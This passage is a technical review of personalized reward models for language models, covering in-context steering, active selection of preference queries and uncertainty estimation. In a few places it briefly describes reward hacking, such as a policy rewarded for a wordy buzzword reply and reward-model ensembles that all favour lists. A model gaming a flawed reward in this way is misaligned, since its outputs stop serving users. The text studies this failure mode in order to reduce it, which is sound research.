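The correlations come from answers that the policy wrote before training. All four rewards improved the policy by at least 13 points. Encouragingly, ICRM did so without a KL penalty or access to the answers, but the fixed Bradley-Terry model did too, so steering may not have been necessary.

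The differences between the trained policies are too small to rank them. With 500 problems and an accuracy near 50 percent, the standard error of each policy's accuracy is √(0.5 × 0.5/500), or about 2.2 points. For the difference between two independent results, it is about 3.2 points. ICRM's lead is 3.4 points (17 problems) over the exact checker and 2.4 points (12 problems) over the Bradley-Terry model. Because every policy answered the same 500 problems, the standard error of these differences may be somewhat smaller than 3.2 points, but training with another random seed could change the results.

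The result for λ = 0.5 is another reason for caution. ICRM's scores correlated with correctness almost as well at λ = 0.5 as at λ = 0.1, but the resulting policy solved 18 fewer problems. That gap is larger than the λ = 0.1 version's lead over the checker.

A learned reward could plausibly beat an exact checker. The checker gives every correct answer the same score, so GRPO gets no training signal from a group of eight answers that are all right or all wrong. For a problem the policy solves 5 percent of the time, about two thirds of groups contain no correct answer. A reward model still ranks the answers in such a group and may favour better reasoning, although it may also favour a style that only resembles good reasoning.

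The base models could also explain the difference between ICRM and the Bradley-Terry model, because ICRM started from Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters and the Bradley-Terry model from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. A Qwen3-4B Bradley-Terry model would have been a fairer baseline, and running ICRM with unrelated comparisons would have shown whether the mathematical ones helped.

The reward formula is also questionable. It multiplies utility by confidence, so the reward depends on an additive constant in the utilities that comparisons don't determine. GRPO subtracts the group's average score, which would remove the constant from plain utilities but not from the product. If the constant were large and positive, the policy would mostly learn to write answers with high confidence values. The correlation of 0.69 suggests that the constant did little damage here, but another training run might produce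 a different constant. Using the utilities alone would avoid the problem.

### Other ways to steer at the time of use

Hong and colleagues compared ICRM with fixed reward models and language-model judges, but not with VPL, NP-BTL or any other method designed to adapt to a user. Several alternatives appeared in 2026, and they differ in what they require from the user and the developer.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REAR*, start from a preference stated in words and need no reward model. In their example, a user wants enjoyable ways to study mathematics but dislikes games. A language model may still suggest a game, because it gives the question too much weight relative to the preference. REAR draws several answers, asks how probable the language model finds each one with and without the stated preference p, and computes

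S(y) = log π(y | x) + κ [log π(y | x, p) − log π(y | x)].

The developer chooses κ. This is the simplest form of the score, in which every token counts equally.

Suppose a suggestion to play a game has a log-probability of −20 without the preference and −21 with it, while a suggestion to form a study group has −25 without it and −22 with it. With κ = 1, the scores are the log-probabilities with the preference, −21 and −22, so the game ranks first. With κ = 2, the scores are −22 and −19, so the study group ranks first.

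Zhang and colleagues justify the method by treating the language model as if it already maximized a reward with a penalty for being too predictable. In a simplified version for whole answers, the probability of an answer is proportional to exp(r₀/β) without the preference and to exp((r₀ + αr_p)/β) with it, where r₀ is the reward for answering the question and r_p is the reward for respecting the preference. The difference between the two log-probabilities is then αr_p/β plus a term that is the same for every answer. Increasing κ gives r_p more weight.

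The formula also has a Bayesian reading. If the language model's probabilities were fully consistent, Bayes' rule would make the bracket equal to log P(p | x, y) − log P(p | x), which measures how much more probable the stated preference becomes given the answer. The score would then be the logarithm of a prior over answers times a likelihood raised to the power κ. Setting κ above 1 deliberately gives the evidence more weight than Bayes' rule would. But REAR doesn't produce a distribution over what the user wants, and the user has to be able to put the preference into words.

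Zhang and colleagues report that REAR outperformed other training-free methods on tests of preference following and role-playing. Their baselines included two methods that change token probabilities and one that uses a language model to judge complete answers. REAR can also score unfinished answers, so it can guide a search that drops unpromising branches early.

*P-GenRM* (2026) uses a reward model that writes an analysis before it gives a score. It samples several analyses of what the user wants, adds the preferences of the most similar users, and combines all the scores. Those users' preferences make up for a new user's short history, much as a prior does. The method needs stored data from other people and several generated analyses for every judgement, whereas ICRM needs one pass per answer and no user records.

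*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) is closer to VPL and to models with shared features. It splits each user's comparisons into a reference set and a target set, infers the user's preferences from the reference set, and computes the personalized reward on the target set. Like VPL, it needs training data that records who made each choice.

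Comparisons in a prompt may not carry enough information. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) analyses a simplified transformer, the type of network behind language models, and finds that binary choices limit what it can learn from its context. One difficulty is that choices barely distinguish a strong preference from an even stronger one. In the Bradley-Terry model, the response with the higher reward is chosen 95 percent of the time when the reward gap is 3 and 99.8 percent of the time when it is 6, so the two gaps look almost identical in a short list of labels.

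To fix this, the paper records how long people take to choose, since they tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger. It divides the average choice by the average response time, which gives a signal proportional to the reward gap. If choices count as +1 and −1, an average choice of 0.8 gives a signal of 0.4 when people take two seconds on average and 0.2 when they take four. The paper proves that the transformer can then adapt correctly to new types of people without retraining, but the proof assumes a linear reward and averages over an unlimited number of people of the same type. One person's response time also depends on how long the answers are and how carefully they read them.

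*Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) examines personalized reward models with and without comparisons in the prompt, and proposes test-time training, which generally means updating a model's weights on the available examples before making a prediction. That could help a model that has learned to ignore its context, but the same fixed weights could no longer be used for every user. The paper notes that adapting a model's parameters to limited feedback raises the risk of overfitting. That risk is serious for users who have made only a handful of comparisons, because even a small LoRA correction has tens of thousands of weights.

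## Which comparisons should a person be asked to make?

People will label only a few pairs, and some pairs reveal much more than others. For example, a choice between two equally long answers doesn't show whether someone likes long answers. With a posterior over the person's preferences, a developer can calculate in advance how much each pair is likely to reveal, because each candidate preference implies a prediction of how the person would choose. Choosing pairs this way is called active learning. A single fitted reward model doesn't allow this, because a prediction of 0.5 could mean either that the model lacks evidence or that the person likes both answers equally.

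### Volume removal and information gain

Sadigh and colleagues chose questions for their driving robot by volume removal. An answer multiplies the belief in each weight vector w by the probability that w gave to that answer. Before rescaling, the beliefs add up to less than one, and the missing part is the volume removed. If p is the probability of choosing A, averaged over the current beliefs, the expected volume removed is

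p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

The maximum is 0.5, when p = 0.5. Volume removal therefore favours questions whose answers are hard to predict, whatever the reason.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proposed using information gain instead. It measures uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and zero for a certain outcome. The information gain of a question is the expected drop in the entropy of w, which also equals

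H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w).

The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even with the person's weights known, so it measures how inconsistently the person would answer. A good question is easy for the person to answer, but the learner is still uncertain what the answer will be.

The driving example has three equally likely candidates, which reward speed, distance or both equally. Drive A is one unit faster than drive B but keeps one unit less distance. The candidates give probabilities of 0.73, 0.27 and 0.5 that the person will pick A. These average 0.5, so the entropy of the answer is 1 bit. The entropies under the separate candidates are 0.84, 0.84 and 1 bits, which average 0.893, so the gain is 1 − 0.893 = 0.107 bits. The entropy of the beliefs about the candidates falls by the same amount, from 1.585 to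 1.478 bits, whichever drive the person picks.

| Question | Predicted probabilities of A | Expected volume removed | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical drives | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A one unit faster, one unit closer | 0.73, 0.27, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.107 |
| A three units faster, three units closer | 0.95, 0.05, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.483 |

Volume removal gives all three questions the same score, although the answer to the first provides no information. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a pair of identical options always gets the highest possible score under volume removal. They argue that the method had worked in practice only because the optimizers often got stuck on other questions before finding this one.

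### Questions that are easy to answer

Suppose a household robot needs to learn how fast a person wants it to reach for a plate, and every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally plausible. With volume removal, the robot would ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. This question splits the range in half, but nobody could answer it reliably. Information gain penalizes such a question because the answer would be close to random for almost any preference.

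Bıyık and colleagues compared the two criteria in four simulated tasks, including driving and tossing objects into baskets, with 100 simulated users. Information gain learned the users' weights faster in all four and led to fewer wrong answers, especially early on. Letting users answer "about equal" reduced mistakes and helped volume removal in particular, because identical options no longer received its highest score.

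They then recruited 15 people for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a Fetch robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each question. People rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In driving and tossing, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. The study supports information gain over volume removal, but it had no group with random questions, so it doesn't show how much a person gains from active learning itself.

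The same calculation can determine when to stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's expected gain and stop when no question's gain exceeds its penalty. If the time a question takes is given a penalty of 0.2 bits, the one-unit question above isn't worth asking, but the three-unit question is. They prove that this rule is optimal for maximizing total information minus total penalties, because earlier answers can only reduce the expected gain from a given question, so a question that isn't worth asking now won't become worth asking later. The developer still has to decide how many bits a minute of someone's time is worth.

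A larger difference between two options doesn't always make the choice easier, although the Bradley-Terry model assumes it does. In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) point out that people also give unreliable answers when the options are entirely dissimilar. Their model of choice allows for this. Their method, Info-Synth, designs questions by maximizing an information-based score over a continuous space. A designed question may not match any available pair, so they add two ways to select questions from a fixed set. They tested the framework on text summaries and on tuning the controller of a simulated robot.

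### Asking several questions at once

Updating the posterior and searching for the best question after every answer takes time. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) reports that participants in Palan and colleagues' robot study complained about the speed. Preparing a batch of questions reduces the waiting and lets several people with similar preferences answer in parallel. But the questions with the highest individual gains are often nearly the same. In the driving example, the three-unit question gains 0.48 bits, and a second copy in the same batch adds only 0.26.

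In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) proposed several ways to keep a batch of questions varied. They sampled 500,000 possible questions, kept the 200 that scored highest under a form of volume removal, and reduced these to ten. One method divides the 200 questions into ten clusters by their feature differences and takes the most central question from each. Another, successive elimination, repeatedly finds the two most similar questions and discards the less informative one until ten remain.

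Given enough questions, successive elimination provably removes nearly as much volume as the best strategy that picks questions one at a time. However, the guarantee is loose. With batches of ten, it takes about 23 times as many questions (10 × ln 10) to guarantee removing at least 90 percent as much volume. The proof counts only the best question in each batch, so batches should do much better in practice.

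The 2024 paper replaces volume removal with information gain and selects batches with a determinantal point process, a probability distribution over sets that favours varied ones. In its usual form, the weight of a pair of questions is a²b²(1 − s²), where a and b are scores for how informative the questions are and s is their similarity. Two questions with scores of 1 and a similarity of 0.9 get a weight of 0.19. Replacing one with a less informative question that has a score of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.1 to the other raises the weight to 0.63.

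### PreferenceEKF: a running posterior for a neural network

Calculating information gain requires samples from the posterior, so robotics researchers mostly used it with rewards that had few weights. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) extended it to small neural networks with a method called PreferenceEKF. The paper's standard network has two hidden layers of 64 units, with 4,096 weights between those layers alone.

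1. They train the network on eight labelled pairs and save 200 snapshots of its weights along the way.
2. A singular value decomposition finds the main directions in which the snapshots differ. From then on, the weights can move only along these directions: θ = θ* + Az, where θ* is the last snapshot, A contains the directions and z is a list of 200 numbers.
3. The belief about z starts as a Gaussian with mean zero.
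4. After each answer, an extended Kalman filter updates the mean and covariance of z. Kalman filters are a standard tool for tracking moving objects from noisy measurements, and here the measurement is the person's choice.

The update is easiest to follow when z is a single number with mean m and variance v. Let p be the predicted probability of choosing A, h the rate at which p changes with z, and V the assumed variance of the measurement noise. The choice y is 1 for A and 0 for B. The filter computes

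K = vh / (h²v + V),

then changes the mean to m + K(y − p) and the variance to v − Khv. The bigger the surprise, y − p, the further the mean moves.

Suppose m = 0, v = 1, p = 0.5 and h = 0.25, and the person chooses A. Zhou and Biyik set V to 0.07, which gives a new mean of 0.94 and variance of 0.53. But under the Bradley-Terry model, a choice with p = 0.5 has a variance of 0.25. Setting V to 0.25 would give a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.80. The fixed V therefore produces a larger update from a close comparison than the choice model justifies. It may suit their simulated users, who answered wrongly about 5 to 15 percent of the time, but less consistent people would probably need a larger V. Zhou and Biyik report that performance is sensitive to the noise settings, and that a small V combined with a wide prior leads to overfitting.

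Zhou and Biyik tested PreferenceEKF on 12 datasets of simulated running robots, a robot hand twirling a pen, and mazes. Each run used 60 questions from a pool of 150,000 pairs of short clips, and they calculated the gain using 100 networks sampled from the posterior. PreferenceEKF predicted held-out choices as well as or better than four alternatives, and was much faster. A run with chosen questions took it 12 minutes, compared with 355 for a Laplace approximation and 780 for Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling of the last layer. PreferenceEKF was also about five times as fast as an ensemble of five networks. Much of its speed advantage comes from updating on only the latest answer, while the other methods went back over all the earlier ones. It was still the fastest when every method had a similar computing budget.

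Choosing the questions helped less consistently. The table shows how much each method improved when questions were chosen by information gain instead of at random, measured by the log-likelihood of held-out choices across the whole run.

| Method | Improvement over random questions | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Ensemble | 0.12 | < 0.001 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |
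| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Last-layer sampling | 0.03 | < 0.001 |

In this experiment, a better way of learning from the answers helped more than better questions. When both methods chose their questions, PreferenceEKF beat the ensemble by 0.05. Choosing questions improved PreferenceEKF by only 0.01, so even with random questions it would still have been about 0.04 ahead of an ensemble that chose its questions carefully.

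Zhou and Biyik also tried two simpler criteria for choosing questions, and neither helped PreferenceEKF. One picks the pair on which the sampled networks disagree most about the winner. The other picks the pair whose answer has the highest entropy, which ranks two-option questions exactly as volume removal does.

When the answers came from crowd workers, none of the five methods did better with chosen questions than with random ones, and all predicted the workers' choices poorly. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the workers' preferences differed, which a single Gaussian can't represent well. In the simulated tasks, policies trained on the rewards from all five methods performed about equally well, even though some of the reward models were better than others.

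### From robots to language models

VPL, which infers a hidden vector for each user, can also choose its questions by expected information gain about that vector, while the reward model's weights stay fixed. In a simulated control task, this matched the performance of random selection with half as many questions. The VPL paper suggests that the method could carry over to language models, but does not test this.

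The calculation treats every possible set of answers as equally likely, which is a rough approximation. In the earlier example, 40 percent of users prefer short responses, the rest prefer long ones, and everyone chooses the type they prefer 90 percent of the time. If someone answers two questions about length, the probability is 0.33 that they choose the short response both times, 0.49 that they choose the long one both times, and 0.09 for each mixed result.

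This example also shows that the value of a question depends on what the distribution is over. With enough data, a model of the whole population accurately predicts that people choose the short answer 42 percent of the time, so another question about length would add almost no information. A model of one new user also predicts 0.42, but the question has a gain of 0.51 bits because the answer helps to identify the user's type. A developer who selects questions using uncertainty about a pooled model's weights could therefore skip the questions most useful for personalization.

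Bayesian RLHF, from *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, uses a posterior over a shared reward model's last layer. For each prompt, the language model writes several answers. The method draws one set of weights from the posterior and takes the answer that they score highest, a technique called Thompson sampling. It then picks a rival answer y using

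J(y) = α S_spar(y) + (1 − α) S_var(y).

S_spar is higher for answers that the reward model rates as strong. S_var is the posterior variance of the probability that the best answer beats y. This variance is zero if the probability is 0.5 under every plausible setting of the weights, and 0.16 if it is 0.9 under half of them and 0.1 under the rest. Like information gain, S_var is therefore low when the two answers are close under every plausible setting. The method standardizes both scores across the candidate answers before combining them.

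The first test was to find the minimum of the Rosenbrock function, a curved valley often used to test optimizers, from comparisons alone. In two dimensions, Bayesian RLHF ended with 44 percent less error than a method based on Gaussian processes. In ten dimensions, the Gaussian process method ran out of memory after 650 questions, while Bayesian RLHF completed all 4,000. These results show that a neural network with a Bayesian last layer scales better than a Gaussian process. They provide little evidence about the value of choosing questions, because both methods chose their questions.

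The language test did compare chosen pairs with random ones. It used Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, and another reward model labelled the pairs instead of a person. The table shows how accurately the trained reward models predicted held-out preferences.

| Questions | Random pairs | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 (average of three runs) | 0.561 | 0.596 | 0.597 | 0.593 |
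| 3,500 (one run) | 0.549 | 0.587 | 0.616 | 0.635 |

Choosing pairs helped at every setting, but the accuracies are low, given that guessing would score 0.5. Accuracy with random pairs also fell as the number of questions grew, which suggests the results vary a lot between runs. With 3,500 questions, the best setting was α = 1, which ignores S_var. The posterior still influences the choice of the first answer through Thompson sampling, but some of the improvement may come simply from comparing stronger answers.

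### Choosing questions for one user

Information gain and updating after each answer work the same way for language models as for robots, but in practice the features, the available questions and the effort of answering them differ. A driving robot has a handful of known features, and its designers can create two drives that differ along exactly the trade-off they want to ask about. A language model has to generate the answers to be compared first. Eight sampled answers give only 28 pairs, most of which may differ in several ways at once. Reading two long answers also takes a person more effort than watching two short clips.

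*Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) avoids the need for a small set of features by comparing a new user with earlier ones. The system starts with a probability distribution over the earlier users and asks the new user to choose between pairs of screens. It picks the pair it expects to reveal most about which earlier users the new user resembles, then updates the distribution with Bayes' rule after each answer. It predicts the new user's other choices by weighting the labels that similar users gave to similar screens.

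*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) narrows the problem to a single prompt, so the system doesn't have to learn a reward that applies to every topic. The language model writes a pool of answers, and the system asks the user to compare a few pairs of them, then returns one answer from the pool. The paper notes that Bayesian active learning often takes too many questions to be practical for this purpose.

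*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, 2026) collects comparisons during normal use. A student asks a short series of questions, and for each one the system shows two answers in different teaching styles, chosen from six, and records which the student prefers. The baseline method learns a prior from earlier students' sessions and updates it during the new student's session. The most informative pair may include a style the student probably dislikes, which conflicts with giving the student the help they came for. The robot studies could mostly ignore this conflict. A language model simulates the students in Puech's benchmark, so their hidden preferences are known, but real students may be less consistent.

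### Random questions are hard to beat

Random selection takes almost no computation, produces varied questions without any special method, and doesn't depend on the posterior being right. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared it with active selection for four language models of up to 7 billion parameters. The study used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. AI judges supplied the labels.

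Active selection did not consistently improve how often the trained models' answers beat those of the starting models. It also made each cycle of selection and training take about 20 times as long. It helped most clearly with Gemma-2B, one of the smaller models, when trained to be harmless. With random pairs and one of the judges, Gemma-2B's average score on general benchmarks fell by 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 15.9, because training went badly wrong in some runs. With active selection, the score hardly changed.

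This is weaker evidence against information gain than it first appears, because the method Oh and colleagues tested has no posterior. It picks the prompts for which the model's answers are most unpredictable, then picks the pairs of answers with the largest gap in the model's implied reward. A large gap means the model already predicts a clear winner, so the label will often be unsurprising. Information gain would favour such a pair only if other plausible rewards predicted a different winner. The 20-fold slowdown is also a bigger drawback when an AI judge can label pairs quickly than when each label takes a person several minutes.

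Some evidence from people favours active selection. In the mini-golf experiment, the Gaussian process predicted choices better and found better-rated shots after informative questions than after random ones, though only ten people took part, each with a single stable set of targets. But PreferenceEKF gained nothing from actively choosing questions for crowd workers. The first system to learn Atari games from human comparisons chose clips by ensemble disagreement, and *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* notes that the system's creators found this worsened performance on some tasks.

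Active selection improves more on random selection when revealing questions are rare. Suppose a developer wants to know which of two types a user belongs to, and the user's choice on any pair where the types disagree would reveal the answer. If the types disagree on half of all pairs, random selection needs two questions on average to find a revealing one. If they disagree on a quarter of pairs, as in the earlier example with correlated helpfulness and honesty scores, it needs four. If they disagree on one pair in fifty, it needs fifty, which is more than most people will answer. Active selection could find a revealing pair immediately, but only if the model can already predict where the types disagree.

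## When can the reported uncertainty be trusted?

Choosing questions by information gain and penalizing uncertain answers both work only if the uncertainty is accurate. When a model gives a choice an 80 percent probability, people should make that choice about 80 percent of the time. The uncertainty should be larger for answers unlike the training data, fall when someone provides relevant comparisons, and stay the same when the comparisons are irrelevant. Above all, it should be high for answers that the model scores wrongly, because best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning tend to find them.

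### Calibrated on average

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies. Calibration is the easiest property to measure because it requires only labelled test pairs. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions with similar probabilities and averages the gap between the predicted and actual frequency in each group.

Good calibration on average doesn't guarantee the other properties. Suppose a reward model gives its preferred answer an 80 percent chance of winning in each of 1,000 test pairs. It is right on about 84 percent of the 900 familiar pairs and 44 percent of the 100 unusual ones. That makes it right 80 percent of the time overall, so its calibration error is zero. If a language model trained against it writes mostly unusual answers, the reward model's 80 percent predictions will be right only 44 percent of the time on those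 answers.

A calibrated model can still be uninformative. If the two answers in each test pair appear in random order, a model that always gives the first answer a 0.5 probability of being preferred is perfectly calibrated.

The test also does not check the width of a distribution. Beta(1,1) and Beta(50,50) both predict 0.5 for the next label, so a tester with one label per pair cannot tell which is right. The tester would need several labels for the same pair, or would need to measure how far new evidence moves the prediction.

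### Four methods in one framework

*RewardUQ* (2026), from researchers at ETH Zurich, compares four methods that each give an answer a reward r and an uncertainty u.

| Method | Source of the uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Ensemble of heads | 20 small networks on top of one frozen language model |
| LoRA ensemble | 8 separately trained LoRA corrections |
| Dropout | 20 random masks applied before the last layer of a model trained with DPO |
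| Bayesian head | Laplace approximation over one linear last layer |

The reward and uncertainty define an interval from r − βu to r + βu, where the developer chooses β. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two answers don't overlap. Let w be the model's accuracy, C the share of all pairs that it ranks confidently and correctly, and F the share that it ranks confidently but wrongly. The ranking score is

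C / (w + 0.2(1 − w)) − F / ((1 − w) + 0.2w).

Suppose two models are each right on 80 percent of pairs. The first is confident and right on 40 percent of all pairs, and confident and wrong on 2 percent, and it scores 0.42. The second is confident about every pair and scores 0.40. The more cautious model scores slightly higher, although both have the same accuracy.

*RewardUQ* also measures the calibration of the predicted probabilities and of the upper and lower bounds that the intervals imply. The measure for bounds penalizes only bounds that are too tight. A model that gave every pair bounds of 0 and 1 would have no error on this measure, so a good result means little without a good ranking score.

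The researchers trained the models on three datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench. They started either from Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or from Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of Qwen3 models already fine-tuned as reward models on about 26 million comparisons.

The Bayesian head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it when the training data came from UltraFeedback. The choice of starting model and its size mattered more than the method. The Bayesian head and the ensemble of heads, which both keep the language model frozen, did much better starting from Skywork than from plain Qwen3, where they did worse than the LoRA ensemble and dropout. This makes sense, because uncertainty in the last layer is useful only if the features beneath it are good. Larger models scored higher, but the gains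 shrank with size, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. Calibration errors were mostly below 0.1 for all four methods, so they did little to distinguish the methods.

The interval widths depend heavily on the researchers' choices. They set β to 2 for the ensemble of heads and dropout but to 0.5 for the Bayesian head. To save computation, they also left out a factor in the Bayesian head's curvature that reduces the weight of each comparison to a quarter or less. Each comparison therefore counts as at least four times as informative as it should. Where the data outweigh the prior, this makes the standard deviation at most half what the Laplace approximation would give. These intervals may rank predictions well, but they can't be trusted as 95 percent intervals.

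Each interval also describes the reward of a single answer, not the difference between two rewards. If two answers are nearly identical, both rewards may be very uncertain even when there is good evidence that one answer is slightly better. Their intervals would then overlap, and *RewardUQ* would count the prediction as unconfident.

The study deliberately leaves out reinforcement learning. RewardBench contains a fixed set of answers, none of them written to exploit the models being tested. The rankings therefore don't show which method would best detect over-optimization.

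### Measuring a variance with five models

Even if an ensemble were a true sample from the posterior, a few members would give a poor estimate of the posterior's variance. Hahami and colleagues give the relative error as √(2/(K − 1)) for K members, which is 71 percent for five members. Reducing it to 10 percent would take about 200. Selecting among thousands of candidate answers makes the problem worse, because the answers whose variance the ensemble underestimates receive too small a penalty and are more likely to be chosen.

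Their paper, which is theoretical, also derives a penalty from a worst-case argument. Imagine an adversary who may replace the posterior over an answer's reward with a less favourable distribution, but who pays β times the KL divergence between the two. The worst average reward, including that payment, is

−β log E[exp(−r/β)].

A large β makes this equal to the posterior mean, and a β near zero makes it equal to the lowest reward any member gives. For a Gaussian posterior, it is the mean minus 1/(2β) times the variance, which resembles the variance penalty Yang and colleagues used with Laplace-LoRA.

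Suppose eight members of an ensemble give an answer a reward of 3 and two give it −1. The average is 2.2.

| β | Exact formula | Gaussian formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.06 | 2.06 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −3.49 |

At β = 0.25, the Gaussian formula gives a reward far below −1, the score given by the most critical members. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it as the default for small ensembles, because the rest of the distribution's shape is even harder to estimate from a few members than its variance. A developer who wants strong caution must therefore choose between a formula that is sensitive to a single low score and one that can give an impossible result.

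### Intervals with a guarantee

Conformal prediction uses held-out examples to adjust the width of a network's intervals. This guarantees that the intervals are wide enough on average, even if the network is poor. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to reward models trained on ratings instead of comparisons.

The UARM network predicts a series of quantiles for each answer, such as the ratings it has a 10 percent and a 20 percent chance of falling below. Neighbouring quantiles divide the possible ratings into slices. The method finds how many adjacent slices it must join to cover about 90 percent of the held-out ratings, then joins that many for every new answer. The joined slices form an interval, which is wide when the quantiles are widely spaced. Its width reflects disagreement among raters as well as lack of data, so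 it doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty alone.

If new answers come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, their ratings fall inside the intervals at least 90 percent of the time. This guarantee is also an average, so it would be satisfied by 98 percent coverage for ordinary answers and 18 percent for the unusual one in ten. Pan and colleagues also prove a guarantee that holds for nearly every answer separately, but only in the limit of unlimited data and if the network's quantiles approach the true ones. The distribution of a policy's answers changes during training, which breaks the conditions of both guarantees. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift could make the intervals unreliable.

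For each method, the researchers ranked test answers by uncertainty and kept the more certain half. The table shows R², the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explained within that half. The ordinary model had no uncertainty estimates, so the researchers picked its half at random.

| Dataset | Ordinary model | Best competing method | UARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.357 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
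| UltraFeedback | 0.563 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.850 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

UARM's intervals evidently help find answers it rates accurately, at least on familiar data. But a method can also do well here just by predicting ratings better. Results for the full test sets would separate the two effects, but the table doesn't include them.

The paper proposes using the intervals in GRPO, which reinforces answers that score above their group's average. The proposed method multiplies each answer's influence on training by S/(S + V), where S is the estimated true variation in reward within the group and V is the answer's noise variance, computed from its interval. If S is 4, an answer with V = 1 keeps 80 percent of its influence and one with V = 36 keeps 10 percent.

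Pan and colleagues illustrate the problem with four replies to a request for a brief, practical tip. A wordy reply full of buzzwords scores 20 and a useful one scores 8, while the group averages 9, so ordinary GRPO reinforces the wordy reply and discourages the useful one. A wide interval for the wordy reply would remove most of its influence, but the method still subtracts the unweighted average of 9, so training would still discourage the useful reply. Pan and colleagues claim in the abstract that UARM reduces reward hacking, but their reported experiments test only the reward model, and they leave broader tests of policy training to future work.

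### What a policy gains from variance estimates

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, did train policies. They fine-tuned ten reward models with 2 billion parameters on the same data and with the same settings, and found that the ten could give one answer widely varying scores. In place of the usual KL penalty, they subtracted

σ² log(π(y) / π₀(y))

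from the reward, where σ² is the variance of the ten scores for answer y. The policy can then move a long way from its starting point where the reward models agree, but has to stay close where they disagree.

They trained 80 GPT-2 policies with this penalty and 80 with an ordinary one, and scored the results with a larger reward model.

| Result over 80 policies | Ordinary penalty | Variance-based penalty |
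|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Variance of scores between policies | 0.076 | 0.012 |
| Policies worse than the starting model | 29% | 5% |

The difference in average score was not statistically significant, but fewer training runs went badly, which could matter a great deal to a developer who can do only one run. A policy that stays closer to its starting point will usually vary less too, so an ordinary KL penalty with a larger weight would have been a useful comparison.

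Six further tests used the language models Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B. Another language model gave each answer a range of scores. Training drew the reward at random from that range, and the evaluation treated the midpoint as the true reward. The risk of ending up worse than the starting model fell in all six tests, for example from 36 to 7 percent in one and from 48 to 41 percent in another. Because the rewards were drawn from the range itself, the range described the noise correctly by design, so these tests show how to use correct uncertainty but not whether a reward model's uncertainty is correct.

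The paper's theory likewise assumes that errors are independent and average to zero. But in Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles, every member learned to reward lists. With such an ensemble, the variance would be low for answers with lists, so Banerjee and colleagues' penalty would let the policy move furthest towards the shared mistake.

### What ICRM's confidence measures

ICRM outputs a Beta distribution whose concentration τ is meant to express confidence. Hong and colleagues describe the reward they build from this distribution as calibrated to the reliability of the steering comparisons. One can test this claim by working out which value of τ minimises the training loss.

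The steps that proved Theorem 3.2 also work when labels disagree. If a share p of the labels for an input favour A and the prior is Beta(a₀, b₀), the loss is lowest for

Beta(a₀ + pN/λ, b₀ + (1 − p)N/λ),

where N is the number of steering comparisons. With a uniform prior, this is the formula from Shen, Ryu and colleagues.

The concentration is a₀ + b₀ + N/λ for any value of p, so at the optimum it depends on the number of steering comparisons in the prompt but not on their content.

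In the earlier example, 40 percent of users prefer short answers and the rest prefer long ones. Let z be the probability that a new user picks the short answer in the next pair, which is 0.9 for users who prefer short answers and 0.1 for the others. To show what is lost, the table compares the standard deviation of z under exact updating with the standard deviation that minimizes ICRM's loss at λ = 0.1.

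| Steering comparisons | Average of z | Exact standard deviation | ICRM's optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| short, short | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| short, long | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| short, long and 14 between equally long answers | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.04 |

After one short choice and one long one, the user could still be either type, so the exact standard deviation is large. ICRM's best output is instead a narrow distribution around 0.43, which would suit a user known to have almost no preference. Adding fourteen comparisons that provide no information about length makes it even narrower. A U-shaped Beta distribution, with most of its weight near 0 and 1, could express this user's uncertainty fairly well, but it doesn't minimise the loss.

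For prompts of the same length, the width at the optimum depends only on the mean and is greatest when the mean is 0.5. An ordinary Bradley-Terry probability already provides that information.

With a fixed KL weight, ICRM's best concentration is the same for every prompt, yet this version followed mixed labels much better than the Bradley-Terry version. Steering can therefore work well without a meaningful measure of confidence.

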